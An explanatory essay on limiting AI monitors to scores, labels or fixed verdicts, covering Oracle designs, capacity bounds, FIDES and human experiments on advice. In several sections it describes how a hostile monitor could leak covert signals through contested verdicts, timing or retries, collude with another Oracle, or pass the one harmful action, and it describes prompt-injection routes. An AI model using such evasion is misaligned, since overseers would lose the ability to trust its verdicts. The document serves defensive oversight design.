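# Restricting AI monitors to scores, labels and fixed verdicts

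## What a low-bandwidth verdict is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI monitor is a model that reviews what another AI system or a person does or proposes to do, and reports to a recipient that can act on its findings. Some monitors report in prose, while others are allowed to give only a verdict: a score, a label, or one item from a list the designer fixed beforehand. Such a verdict is called low-bandwidth because it can carry very little information. The idea is older than the systems that now use it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed that a powerful question-answering AI pick its answers from a list of safe ones, in the extreme case just yes or no, so that it could not talk its users into setting it free.

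Part of the demand for monitors comes from human fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, and describes people no longer looking closely at what they approve. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since most of what a coding agent does deserves approval. But a person who clicks "approve" all day is a weak safeguard, and the obvious substitute is a second model that checks the agent's actions.

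### A monitor with 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose a haulage company uses AI agents to plan routes, answer drivers' messages and keep the rosters. The agents propose 10,000 actions a day. A monitor reviews each action before it runs and can answer only "allow", "block" or "escalate". Escalating holds the action until a human overseer decides. Nearly all the actions are routine, such as changing a delivery slot or ordering fuel. A few hundred are ethically contested, meaning that careful people who knew all the facts would still disagree about them.

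For example, a driver tells the scheduling agent that he blacked out twice this week and asks it to keep this between them. The agent proposes to forward his message to his supervisor. Forwarding it would break a confidence and he might lose his job, but if the agent keeps quiet, a man who has been blacking out stays in charge of a lorry.

The scale is realistic. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment where it can do little harm, and must ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A separate reviewing agent judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped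 to ask the user after the other three, which is close to what the "escalate" verdict does at the haulage company.

### From one bit to free text

Designers can choose how much information a monitor's output format allows. For the driver's message, the same monitor might produce any of the following.

| Output format | What the monitor emits |
|---|---|
| One bit (allow or block) | block |
| Fixed list | escalate |
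| Numeric score, 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Category codes | escalate; H2 (discloses health data); T1 (danger to third parties) |
| Verbatim quotations | escalate; "blacked out twice since Monday"; "please keep this between us" |
| Free-text report | "The driver asked for confidence, but two blackouts in a week endanger other road users, and he is unlikely to come forward himself. Forwarding is justified, and nobody would forgive a delay." |

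A one-bit monitor must assign a contested case to one of two labels. Many working tools have this limit. *SafePred* (2026) compares several guardrails for computer-using agents, and because some of them can only label a step safe or unsafe, it tests all of them on that choice. Adding a third label, "escalate", barely increases the format's capacity (the most information it can carry) and lets the monitor hand over a case it cannot settle.

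A score lets a monitor's user, rather than its maker, decide which actions are acceptable. As Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out, the builder of a binary monitor has already set the threshold, whereas the user of a 1-to-10 scale can set it at 7 or at 4. The haulage company could block at 8 and escalate from 5. This works only if a 6 means the same thing from day to day and from model to model, and Apollo's results on that are discouraging. In one case, an agent told only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored this 2, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. An overseer also shouldn't treat a score as a probability. One of the monitor prompts in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of agents that cheat on their tasks, asks for a number between 0 and 1 and specifies that it is a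 rating.

A monitor can add a category code to its verdict to show what kind of problem it found. The block rules that ship with Claude Code's monitor fall into four groups that could serve as codes: destroying or exfiltrating data, degrading security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting others. None of them fits the driver's message well. A list of codes covers only the problems its author foresaw, so it often leaves out contested cases.

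A monitor limited to verbatim quotations chooses what to quote but adds no wording of its own. The nearest existing design is in *training deliberative monitors for black box scheming*, where a written specification sets out which behaviours the monitor should flag, what evidence it should cite and how it should score severity. *Hacking or Just Failing?* has a more restricted variant, in which the monitor fills in a checklist of event numbers from a log before it gives a score, so that a reader can look up each event. The monitor can still slant its report by what it selects. If it leaves out "please keep this between us", the driver's case looks as if it is only about road safety.

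The free-text report in the table gives the most information, including some that an overseer would want, such as the guess that the driver will not come forward. But its last clause, "Nobody would forgive a delay", adds no fact about the driver and appeals to the overseer's fear of blame. This is mild manipulation, meaning influence on an overseer's decision by means other than accurate and relevant information.

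Systems can also combine formats. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation has one field for a fixed decision, set to "deny", and another for a free-text reason. Because the fields are separate, a designer can send the decision and the reason to different places, or withhold the reason entirely.

### Reading, reasoning and emitting

A low-bandwidth verdict restricts only what reaches the recipient, not what the monitor reads or what it writes while reasoning. Discussions of monitors often conflate the three.

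Restricting what a monitor reads protects it from the agent, while restricting what it outputs protects the recipient from the monitor. A system can have either restriction without the other. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose and the results its tools return, and so calls the monitor "reasoning-blind". This is meant to stop the agent from arguing its way past the monitor with lines such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". The monitor's denials still go back to the agent with a reason attached. The Codex reviewer, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it, also returns a rationale with its decision. It reads more than Anthropic's monitor does, since it sees the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but it doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

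Whether a monitor reasons in writing before it gives a verdict is a separate choice. Claude Code's monitor first answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces, and then reasons in writing only about the actions it flagged. The haulage monitor could write two pages on the driver, weighing his privacy against the safety of everyone else on the road, and then output "escalate". The company could delete the pages, show them to the overseer, or keep them in a sealed log that only an auditor may open. The worry that one-word answers lead to hasty judgment therefore applies mainly to monitors that write nothing before they answer.

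### A person, a program or a model in training

All this assumes that the monitor might be unreliable or even hostile. The monitor is a language model too, often closely related to the one it watches. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns of a circle in which AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI, making oversight another target for attack. The harm a bad monitor can do depends on who or what receives its output.

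When the recipient is a person, the danger is persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, and measured how far each shifted the other party's agreement on a 100-point scale. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, and still led by 4.1 points after those debaters had trained against them. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50. The paper lists people who audit AI systems among those whose judgment could suffer.

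That result supports cutting the text down, with two reservations. First, the slowed AI still matched the coached debaters, who had moved people 9.7 points further than a neutral chat did, so 50-word messages are far from harmless. The experiment did not test one-word verdicts. Second, Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it supplied, and some of that influence may have been legitimate. A limit on length removes honest information along with manipulation.

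When the recipient is a program, the danger is prompt injection rather than persuasion. An attacker hides instructions in material a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Suppose the haulage monitor writes free-text reports, and a second AI agent reads them and carries out the approved actions. A hidden instruction such as "approve all refunds today" could pass through the monitor's report to the agent that can issue refunds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by limiting what the exposed model can output. In its example, a separate isolated model reads each file and reports only whether it contains an invoice, and another agent emails the files that do. At worst, a malicious file can get itself wrongly labelled as an invoice.

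The restriction gives real but narrow protection. One wrong label can matter a great deal if a serious action depends on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also note that yes-or-no answers have a specific weakness, because an attacker can bundle a permitted request with a forbidden one so that a single answer has to cover both. Verbatim quotations offer little protection because they can reproduce the attacker's sentence word for word, even though they look safe to a human reader.

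The third recipient is a model in training. Developers often have one model judge another's outputs and then train the second model, the student, on the judgments. The judge's traits can pass to the student through the pattern of its choices. This is a covert signal, information that the outputs carry but that their stated meaning does not convey. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, made a judge model prefer a particular animal and had it choose between number sequences that a neutral student had written. Training on those choices, one bit each, shifted the student's own preference toward the animal, though the effect varied by animal. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found similar small shifts when the student received only a judge's scores. They established the transfer in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups and detected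 none with judges from a different model family. A short verdict leaves a persuasive monitor no room to argue and an attacker no place to put instructions, but it gives much weaker protection to a student that learns from thousands of verdicts.

### What the restriction should buy, and what it may cost

Advocates hope that fixed verdicts will reduce manipulation. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of AI explanations built to mislead their readers, lists constrained explanation formats among the defences. But an overseer who sees only "escalate" may not decide better than one who reads the monitor's argument. Advocates also hope that a narrower output will carry fewer covert signals, though these might survive in the pattern of 10,000 verdicts a day.

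The first drawback is auditability, because if the monitor blocks an action and records only one word, reviewers may be unable to establish later whether it had a good reason, a bad one or none. The other concern is the quality of judgment, both the monitor's and that of the people who rely on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes the view that effective oversight requires "epistemic access", roughly the means to know what the system is doing and why, and a bare verdict offers little of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that overseers see the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its limits when they decide. The same book cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. This is harder when the output gives them no reasoning to question.

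Text from a monitor can also protect people. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model monitored conversations in which an AI tried to manipulate people, and it privately advised the targets. The advice significantly lowered the manipulator's success rate. A monitor limited to allow, block and escalate could not give such advice. But more text can also make reviews worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as reviewers in 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, and elaborate accounts of how the work was done led susceptible models to confidently reject correct work.

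### Counting the errors

Describing a monitor's accuracy requires two rates. Suppose a panel later reviews one day's 10,000 actions at the haulage company and finds that 100 were bad and 9,900 were acceptable. If the monitor flagged 90 of the bad actions, meaning it blocked or escalated them, its recall is 90% and its false-negative rate, the share of bad actions it missed, is 10%. If it also flagged 99 of the acceptable ones, its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable actions it flagged, is 1%.

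With a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raised 189 flags that day, and 99 of them were false alarms. More than half the flags were false because acceptable actions outnumbered bad ones by 99 to 1. The guardrails that *SafePred* compares had false-positive rates between 2.5% and 6.2%, which would mean roughly 250 to 610 false alarms a day at the haulage company. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% for its deployed monitor, which would mean about 40 a day there. It also reports a false-negative rate of 17%, based on only 52 actions where an agent had overstepped.

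Lowering the escalation threshold to raise recall also raises the false-positive rate. If the company escalates actions that score 4 or higher, instead of 5 or higher, the monitor might catch 97 of the bad actions and flag 495 acceptable ones, raising recall to 97% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The overseer would then have 592 cases to review instead of 189, and may start to approve them without reading them.

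Both calculations depend on the panel's judgments. People can usually agree afterwards on whether deleting a database was bad, but they may disagree about the driver's message, in which case one panel would count a block as a false positive and another would count it as a correct catch. Apollo Research had to build its own answer key, using a chain of several models that scored and corrected one another until the result matched the researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. Doing well against such a key shows that a monitor's verdicts match the judgments of the people who made the key, which doesn't establish that the verdicts are right when an action is contested.

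## Formal arguments: how much a restricted output can carry

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The formal case for short answers comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke. They assume that their question-answering AI, which they call an Oracle, is arbitrarily intelligent and prefers escape from confinement to any other outcome. They reason that nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and that a design which works in this worst case should also work in easier ones.

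In the model, a question puts the Oracle in a start state, where it chooses one output from the set o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, lead to an end state, where the Oracle receives a reward that depends on its answer. The output e is the escape action, a message that would eventually bring about the Oracle's release. Escape has the highest reward, so an Oracle clever enough to find e will choose it, however much the designers reward good answers.

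In the low-bandwidth design, the designers write a list L of permitted answers, satisfy themselves that none of them could lead to an escape, and build the system so that it can output nothing else. The Oracle would still prefer e, but because it can't output e, the best it can do is get the reward for a good answer. For example, if L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward could be (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The reward then ranges from 0 for choosing the worst performer to 1 for choosing the best.

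Even if each item is safe, an Oracle that plans ahead could spread a dangerous message over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the Oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many answers later. This is a stronger condition than wiping the system's memory after every question. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists such resets, along with yes-or-no answers, among the controls that researchers had proposed for Oracles. After a reset, the system can't remember its earlier answers, but if it still valued a later escape, it could send its part of the message and leave the rest to its successors.

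Two Oracles can do the same thing together. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which is enough to pick one item out of 32, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The answer takes 10 bits, so they might ask one Oracle for the first 5 and another for the last 5. Every item in L is safe, but the reader now receives one of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs in L × L, and nobody has checked the pairs. If one of these pairs amounts to an escape message, each Oracle can supply half of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the arrangement only if the designers can verify the first half, reward the first Oracle and terminate it before they run the second. Otherwise the two rewards depend on each other and the Oracles have a reason to collude.

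A monitor that reviews 10,000 actions a day gives a verdict every 8.6 seconds on average. Nobody can settle whether it was right about a contested case, such as the driver who blacked out, before it moves on to the next one, and some cases will never be settled. Even if "allow", "block" and "escalate" are each safe on their own, that doesn't make a sequence of 10,000 verdicts safe. A developer can score each verdict separately in training, which comes close to an episodic reward, but that doesn't establish that the trained model is indifferent to what its later verdicts achieve.

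### Verdicts that change what they predict

The same paper has a second design, the counterfactual Oracle, whose answers can be any length. In rare episodes, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. In all other episodes, the Oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers. The design requires an automatic way to check the hidden answers, which rules out most contested cases.

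A low-bandwidth answer can cause what it predicts, because people read it and act on it. For example, a tip that a share will rise may cause the rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as it would have been if the Oracle had not answered.

A monitor's verdicts often fail this condition because, if the monitor blocks an action, the company never learns whether it would have done any harm. A monitor could therefore avoid any visible disasters by blocking everything. For the related problem of choosing which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the Oracle's choice and one drawn at random, then rewarding the Oracle for the difference. The haulage company could similarly send a random sample of actions to a review panel regardless of the monitor's verdict, though the panel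 could only estimate what a blocked action would have done.

### Who certifies the list?

The argument depends on L, the list of permitted messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe its items as "known or strongly suspected to be safe", and even for a bare yes or no they claim only that an escape is highly unlikely. One way to build the list is to inspect every item. This is easy for three verdicts and manageable for 32, but each extra bit doubles the work, and a 20-bit message has more than a million possible values. The other way is to estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit anything shorter. The paper gives no method for estimating K, and the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't provide one either, since messages of about 50 words still shifted people's views.

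A monitor poses a worse difficulty because the consequence of "allow" depends on the action it releases, whereas each permitted answer in the decision model leads to one fixed end state. The word is harmless as text, but it can buy fuel or delete the rosters, depending on the command it approves. To certify "allow" as safe in every case, somebody would have to certify every action it might release, and the company installed the monitor because nobody had time to do that.

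A designer can certify only that the label itself will not persuade a person or give instructions to a program. This is believable for a short list of labels that a human wrote beforehand. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime that meters the information agents send out, adds that the recipient must understand the options independently of the sender. This condition is easy to break in practice. If the monitor writes its own descriptions of the category codes, those descriptions are free text again, and *L3M* counts any option text derived from secret data as ordinary bytes.

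### Counting the bits in a day of verdicts

The information that can accumulate over repeated verdicts has an exact upper limit. If a monitor chooses each verdict from m options, there are m to the power N possible sequences of N verdicts, so a sequence can carry at most N log₂ m bits, however much the monitor has read. For example, a monitor may read a driver's whole medical file, but a single verdict chosen from three options can reveal at most about 1.6 bits of information about it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives its own limit from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message further can never increase the information it holds about its source.

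These are the ceilings for the haulage company's 10,000 cases a day:

| Output format | Bits per case | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Binary flag, held to a 1% flag rate | 0.081 | 808 |
| Allow or block | 1 | 10,000 |
| Allow, block or escalate | 1.58 | 15,850 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.32 | 33,200 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 6.66 | 66,600 |
| Any combination of 20 category codes | 20 | 200,000 |
| Free text, 300 characters at 8 bits each | 2,400 | 24,000,000 |

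At 8 bits a character, 66,600 bits is about 8,300 characters of text, or several pages. Category codes can carry more than a score, though they may look more restrictive. A monitor that may attach any combination of 20 codes has 2²⁰ possible outputs, so each case can carry 20 bits, three times as much as the 0–100 scale. Limiting it to one code per case would reduce this to 4.3 bits.

A monitor that quotes one continuous passage from a 1,000-word document is choosing among roughly 500,000 passages, so its choice carries at most 19 bits. The quoted words need a separate count because an attacker may have written them.

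The first row of the table uses a different calculation. If something outside the monitor holds flags to a fraction p of cases, the monitor can no longer use most of the possible sequences, and the average information per case cannot exceed the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no flag with probability p = 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.081 bits. Over 10,000 cases, that comes to about 808 bits, or about 100 characters at 8 bits each. This is roughly the information needed to specify which 100 cases are flagged.

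A limit on the flag rate is thus a far stronger restriction than a switch from scores to labels, but it lowers recall. If 150 bad actions turn up on one day and the company accepts only 100 flags, at least 50 of them go through. A looser threshold catches more bad actions but also lets a dishonest monitor convey more information. Escalating at a score of 4 instead of 5 raises the number of flags from 189 to 592 a day, and the ceiling on what a plain flagged-or-not record can carry rises from about 1,350 bits to about 3,240.

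All these figures are upper limits on total information, and an honest monitor uses part of that capacity to report what it found. A dishonest monitor can't use all of it for a covert signal and remain in use, because wrong verdicts on routine cases would show up in a review. A message is easiest to hide in contested cases, where the monitor's judgment is hardest to check. If there are 300 of these in a day and careful reviewers would accept either "allow" or "escalate" for each, the monitor can send 300 bits without giving a verdict they would call a mistake.

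Whether a few hundred bits matter depends on what information could be leaked. *L3M* gives the example of an agent that has read 64 bytes of non-public data and sends two 50-byte requests. It can have leaked at most 64 bytes, because it can't leak more than it read or more than it sent. A monitor that has read nothing secret can't leak a secret, however many verdicts it gives. But 808 bits can carry six 128-bit encryption keys, and one bit can reveal whether a particular driver has a medical problem.

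A covert signal also needs a recipient that can decode it. A tired overseer reading 189 flags will not extract a hidden sentence from their pattern. The agent under review might, if it sees its own verdicts and shares a code with the monitor. A model in training needs no deliberate code, because experiments have measured traits passing to student models through labels alone. The capacity bound covers all of these recipients without any assumption about the code. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) uses a running ledger of capacity because it limits even encodings that a detector has never seen.

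### Timing, silence and error messages

The arithmetic assumes that the recipient sees only the verdict. A real monitor sometimes crashes, times out or returns something malformed, and the recipient can see that too. Counting "no answer" as a fourth outcome alongside the three verdicts raises the ceiling from 1.58 bits a case to 2, or from 15,850 bits a day to 20,000. The bound in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* has the same form, log₂(|D| + 1), where |D| is the number of permitted messages.

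Error messages can add much more. If the monitor's software passes on error text that the monitor influenced, the output includes free text as well as the fixed list of verdicts. Even fifteen distinguishable error codes, added to the three verdicts, would make 18 possible outcomes, which can carry about 4.2 bits.

The delay before a verdict can also carry information, sometimes more than the verdict itself. If the monitor can choose among eight delays that an observer can tell apart, that adds 3 bits per case, or 30,000 bits a day, to a format whose labels carry 10,000. The remedies are simple and effective. The company's software can release every verdict after the same interval, turn every failure into "escalate", and discard anything that is not on the list. But uniform delays make every case as slow as the slowest one, and a monitor that fails often will overwhelm the overseer with escalations.

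Repetition is the easiest channel to overlook. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe such a leak in CaMeL, a system that defends agents by tracking where their data came from. CaMeL's security check runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the tracking does not cover. Whether the check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most such systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but nothing limits the number of attempts, so a program that adapts each try to the last result can extract the whole secret. An agent at the haulage company could do the same if it may resubmit a blocked action in slightly altered form. The company would therefore have to count submissions, not actions, when it works out N. More generally, *L3M* states that the bound holds only if every connection is metered.

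### Typed outputs in FIDES

Capacity limits already appear in designs for working agents, usually to guard against prompt injection. In a stricter version of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' isolated file reader, the "privileged" model that plans and uses tools does not receive the answer of the "quarantined" model that reads the untrusted text. If the privileged model needs an email address from a web page, the quarantined model finds the address and stores it in a variable, and the privileged model tells the email tool to use that variable.

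A planner that sees only a variable's name can't decide what to do next when the plan depends on the variable's content. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) therefore lets a quarantined agent pass a few kinds of value to the privileged one, including integers, true-or-false values and choices from a finite list. These types protect well against injected instructions, since an agent is unlikely to treat a number as a command. They don't all limit how much information can pass, though, because an integer with no fixed range can encode a document of any length. A type limits covert signals only if it has few possible values.

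The security rule in Microsoft's FIDES takes into account how much information an output can carry. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels all the data an agent handles. The labels record whether the data is trusted and who may see it. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the agent's current context, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planner can then send an isolated model a question about the variable and a description of the permitted answer format. Constrained decoding enforces the format by stopping the model from generating any token that would break it.

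Costa and colleagues rank output formats by how much they can carry, from a true-or-false value (bool) to a choice from a fixed list (enum) to free text (string). An answer's label records its format as well as whether it is trusted, so a true-or-false answer derived from an untrusted email is labelled both untrusted and bool. A security policy may allow a consequential action based on such an answer, because the attacker's influence on the planner is at most one bit. It would reject a free-text answer from the same email.

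In their example, a user asks for the three latest emails to be read and a calendar event created if one of them asks for a meeting. The isolated model answers true or false to whether any of them does, and the planner reads only that answer. If it is true, a second query extracts the date, time and guests into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. The email's author still controls the details of the event, because the variable carries them unchanged. The one-bit limit therefore applies only to what influences the plan.

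Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments and 36 attack goals that reach the agent through injected instructions. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers inspected and judged harmless or misclassified, and the completion rates are simple averages over the four environments.

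| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | on | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks with both FIDES and the basic planner. Under those checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, and better ones would probably complete more tasks, but the policy checks don't depend on the model's skill.

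The experiment provides little evidence about typed outputs, because the researchers left constrained decoding out of the version they tested, having found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The zero in the table is therefore evidence for labels and policy checks, and nobody attacked the rule that lets a one-bit answer through. That rule would matter most in tasks where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, and the researchers classified over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks this way.

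### What FIDES does not track

Garby and colleagues object to FIDES on two grounds. The first is that its guarantee for secrets ignores control flow, the influence that data has on which steps a program takes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary, then updates the calendar before sending an email if the salary is high, and after sending it if the salary is low. The salary figure never leaves the system, but anyone who can see the order of the two actions learns one bit about it. An attacker who can arrange many such choices can learn much more, and Garby and colleagues note that such leaks can be made efficient.

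Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only direct flows of secret data to a place where an attacker can see it. Their model excludes timing, the length of network packets and the order of tool calls. They defend this on practical grounds, arguing that a guarantee covering control flow would come close to forbidding an agent that has read anything secret from taking any publicly visible action afterwards. That is a fair point about agents, but the limitation matters for monitors too, because a verdict is meant to change what happens next. If the driver's message sits in a queue for an hour, his colleagues may be able to guess that the monitor found something in it, even though they never see the word "escalate".

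The other objection is that such policies are hard to audit. When a policy lets a small untrusted value through, a reviewer of that run cannot tell whether the value was the harmless answer the designers intended or a leak in the same format. Garby and colleagues propose a formal language, the LLMbda calculus, in which a program must mark each such exception. Their machine-checked proofs show that data cannot influence outputs it shouldn't, even through control flow, except where the program has marked an exception or where a run fails to finish.

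Their version of the small-value rule allows only values from a list of n items that the programmer fixed beforehand. Each exception should therefore pass at most log₂ n bits, though they have not yet proved this bound formally. They note that the rule works for a verdict or a category label but not for a banking agent, which needs account numbers and amounts that no short list can contain.

Tracking more of the flow reduces how many tasks an agent can complete, though the published figures don't isolate the effect. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that commits to a complete plan before it reads anything and checks control flow as well as data. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they switched the checks on. They attribute most of the loss to a broader rule, which rejects any plan that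 passes untrusted data to an action requiring trusted data. SPA makes no exception for small values, so even a single true or false from its quarantined model is as untrusted as the email it came from. This avoids the weakness in the FIDES exception, but the agent can't do the tasks for which Costa and colleagues designed that exception.

### One bit can be the decisive bit

The argument for letting a one-bit answer through is that a lone true or false is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. This is correct, but it doesn't address what the answer decides. In the FIDES example, a wrong bit puts an unwanted meeting in a calendar. With the same design and capacity, a bit could decide whether a company pays an invoice or deletes its backups. Capacity measures how many alternatives a message can distinguish, not how much their consequences differ. For the haulage monitor, the verdict on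 a changed delivery slot and the verdict on the driver's blackouts both take 1.58 bits.

A one-bit verdict can also let through much more than one bit. If a monitor labels an attachment "safe to read" and another agent then reads it, the attacker has delivered a whole document to that agent, although the monitor sent only one bit. Garby and colleagues worry about a similar chain, in which a program accepts one untrusted value as trusted and then uses it to decide whether to accept the next. They sketch a safeguard that marks every accepted value and refuses to accept a marked value a second time. A company using fixed verdicts would need a comparable rule for what an "allow" may release, such as a ban on passing the approved text to any agent that can spend money.

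Lowering the capacity further doesn't remove the problem. Picking out one case among 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits, and even the tightest format in the table leaves 808. A hostile monitor could judge 9,999 actions honestly and allow the one that mattered. If 100 of the actions were bad, its recall would be 99%, well above the 90% of an honest monitor that missed ten by accident. A limit tight enough to rule this out would also keep an honest monitor from identifying the one action that ought to be stopped.

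## Experiments on people: verdicts with and without reasons

The capacity limits bound how much a monitor can tell an overseer, but not how far a single "block" will sway someone who is undecided. Three groups of researchers have run relevant experiments, in which some participants saw only an AI's conclusion and others saw the conclusion with reasons. The participants were recruited online and judged a moral dilemma, news headlines or sentences from a chatbot. None were overseers of AI agents, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy.

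### The bridge dilemma

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) is the closest test for contested cases. It uses the bridge dilemma, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge onto the track, which will kill him. Utilitarians, who want the greatest good for the greatest number, would tend to approve of pushing him, while Kantians object to using a person as a mere means. In earlier surveys, most people judged that pushing him would be wrong.

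Before giving their own judgment, the subjects read a transcript in which someone asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answers came from ChatGPT, which in December 2022 sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the question was worded. Krügel and colleagues picked one answer on each side, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For half the groups, they deleted the argument. They also varied whether the adviser was named as ChatGPT or as an unspecified "moral advisor". Varying the direction of the advice, the format and the adviser gave a 2×2×2 design with eight groups.

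The analysis covers the 1,269 subjects who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows the share who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser | yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | no | 78% | 19% | 59 |

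The argument made no detectable difference for either adviser. ChatGPT's advice had slightly more effect without the argument, though chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.19 for advice to push, 0.49 for advice against).

The experiment detected no difference, but it could have missed a modest one. If the groups were of equal size, the published percentages give a 95% confidence interval for what the argument added to ChatGPT's influence, from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 3. For the moral adviser, the upper end is a gain of about 11 points. Reasons may therefore have had a modest effect, but they can't have accounted for most of the influence.

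The same chatbot had given both answers, so its advice was no better a guide than a coin toss. An overseer who follows a reliable monitor's "block", by contrast, is using evidence, because the monitor is usually right. Nobody in the experiment was trying to manipulate the subjects, yet one sentence of advice with no supporting information shifted the majority from one side to the other.

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants to rate the advice's plausibility from 0 to 6. ChatGPT's advice scored 3.95 with the argument and 3.29 without it, so the argument made the advice seem more plausible without making more people follow it. An overseer who reads a monitor's reasons may likewise feel more confident without being any harder to sway.

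They argue that people take advice because any advice offers a way out of an unpleasant dilemma, and then justify it to themselves afterwards. Their evidence comes from the subjects who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when it included an argument). This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. People who follow an adviser they don't respect may be the ones who found its advice convincing in the first place.

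An earlier experiment by the same team had found similar percentages for advice with an argument, so that half of the result has been replicated. The finding on bare advice rests on this one hypothetical dilemma, which took paid volunteers about five minutes in May 2023. The subjects could answer only that pushing was right or wrong, so the experiment could not detect whether an argument made them more certain without changing their minds. The bare advice was also a full sentence, which is more than the haulage monitor's "block", though close to what some public systems give when people ask them for a moral verdict.

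### False labels on headlines

Reasons did add influence when people judged facts. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its view and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia. For each type of statement, one group saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other saw the label with a short explanation.

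About half the feedback was deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the headline by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

For headlines, the researchers report these changes in belief, in points on the five-point scale:

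| | False headline labelled true | True headline labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

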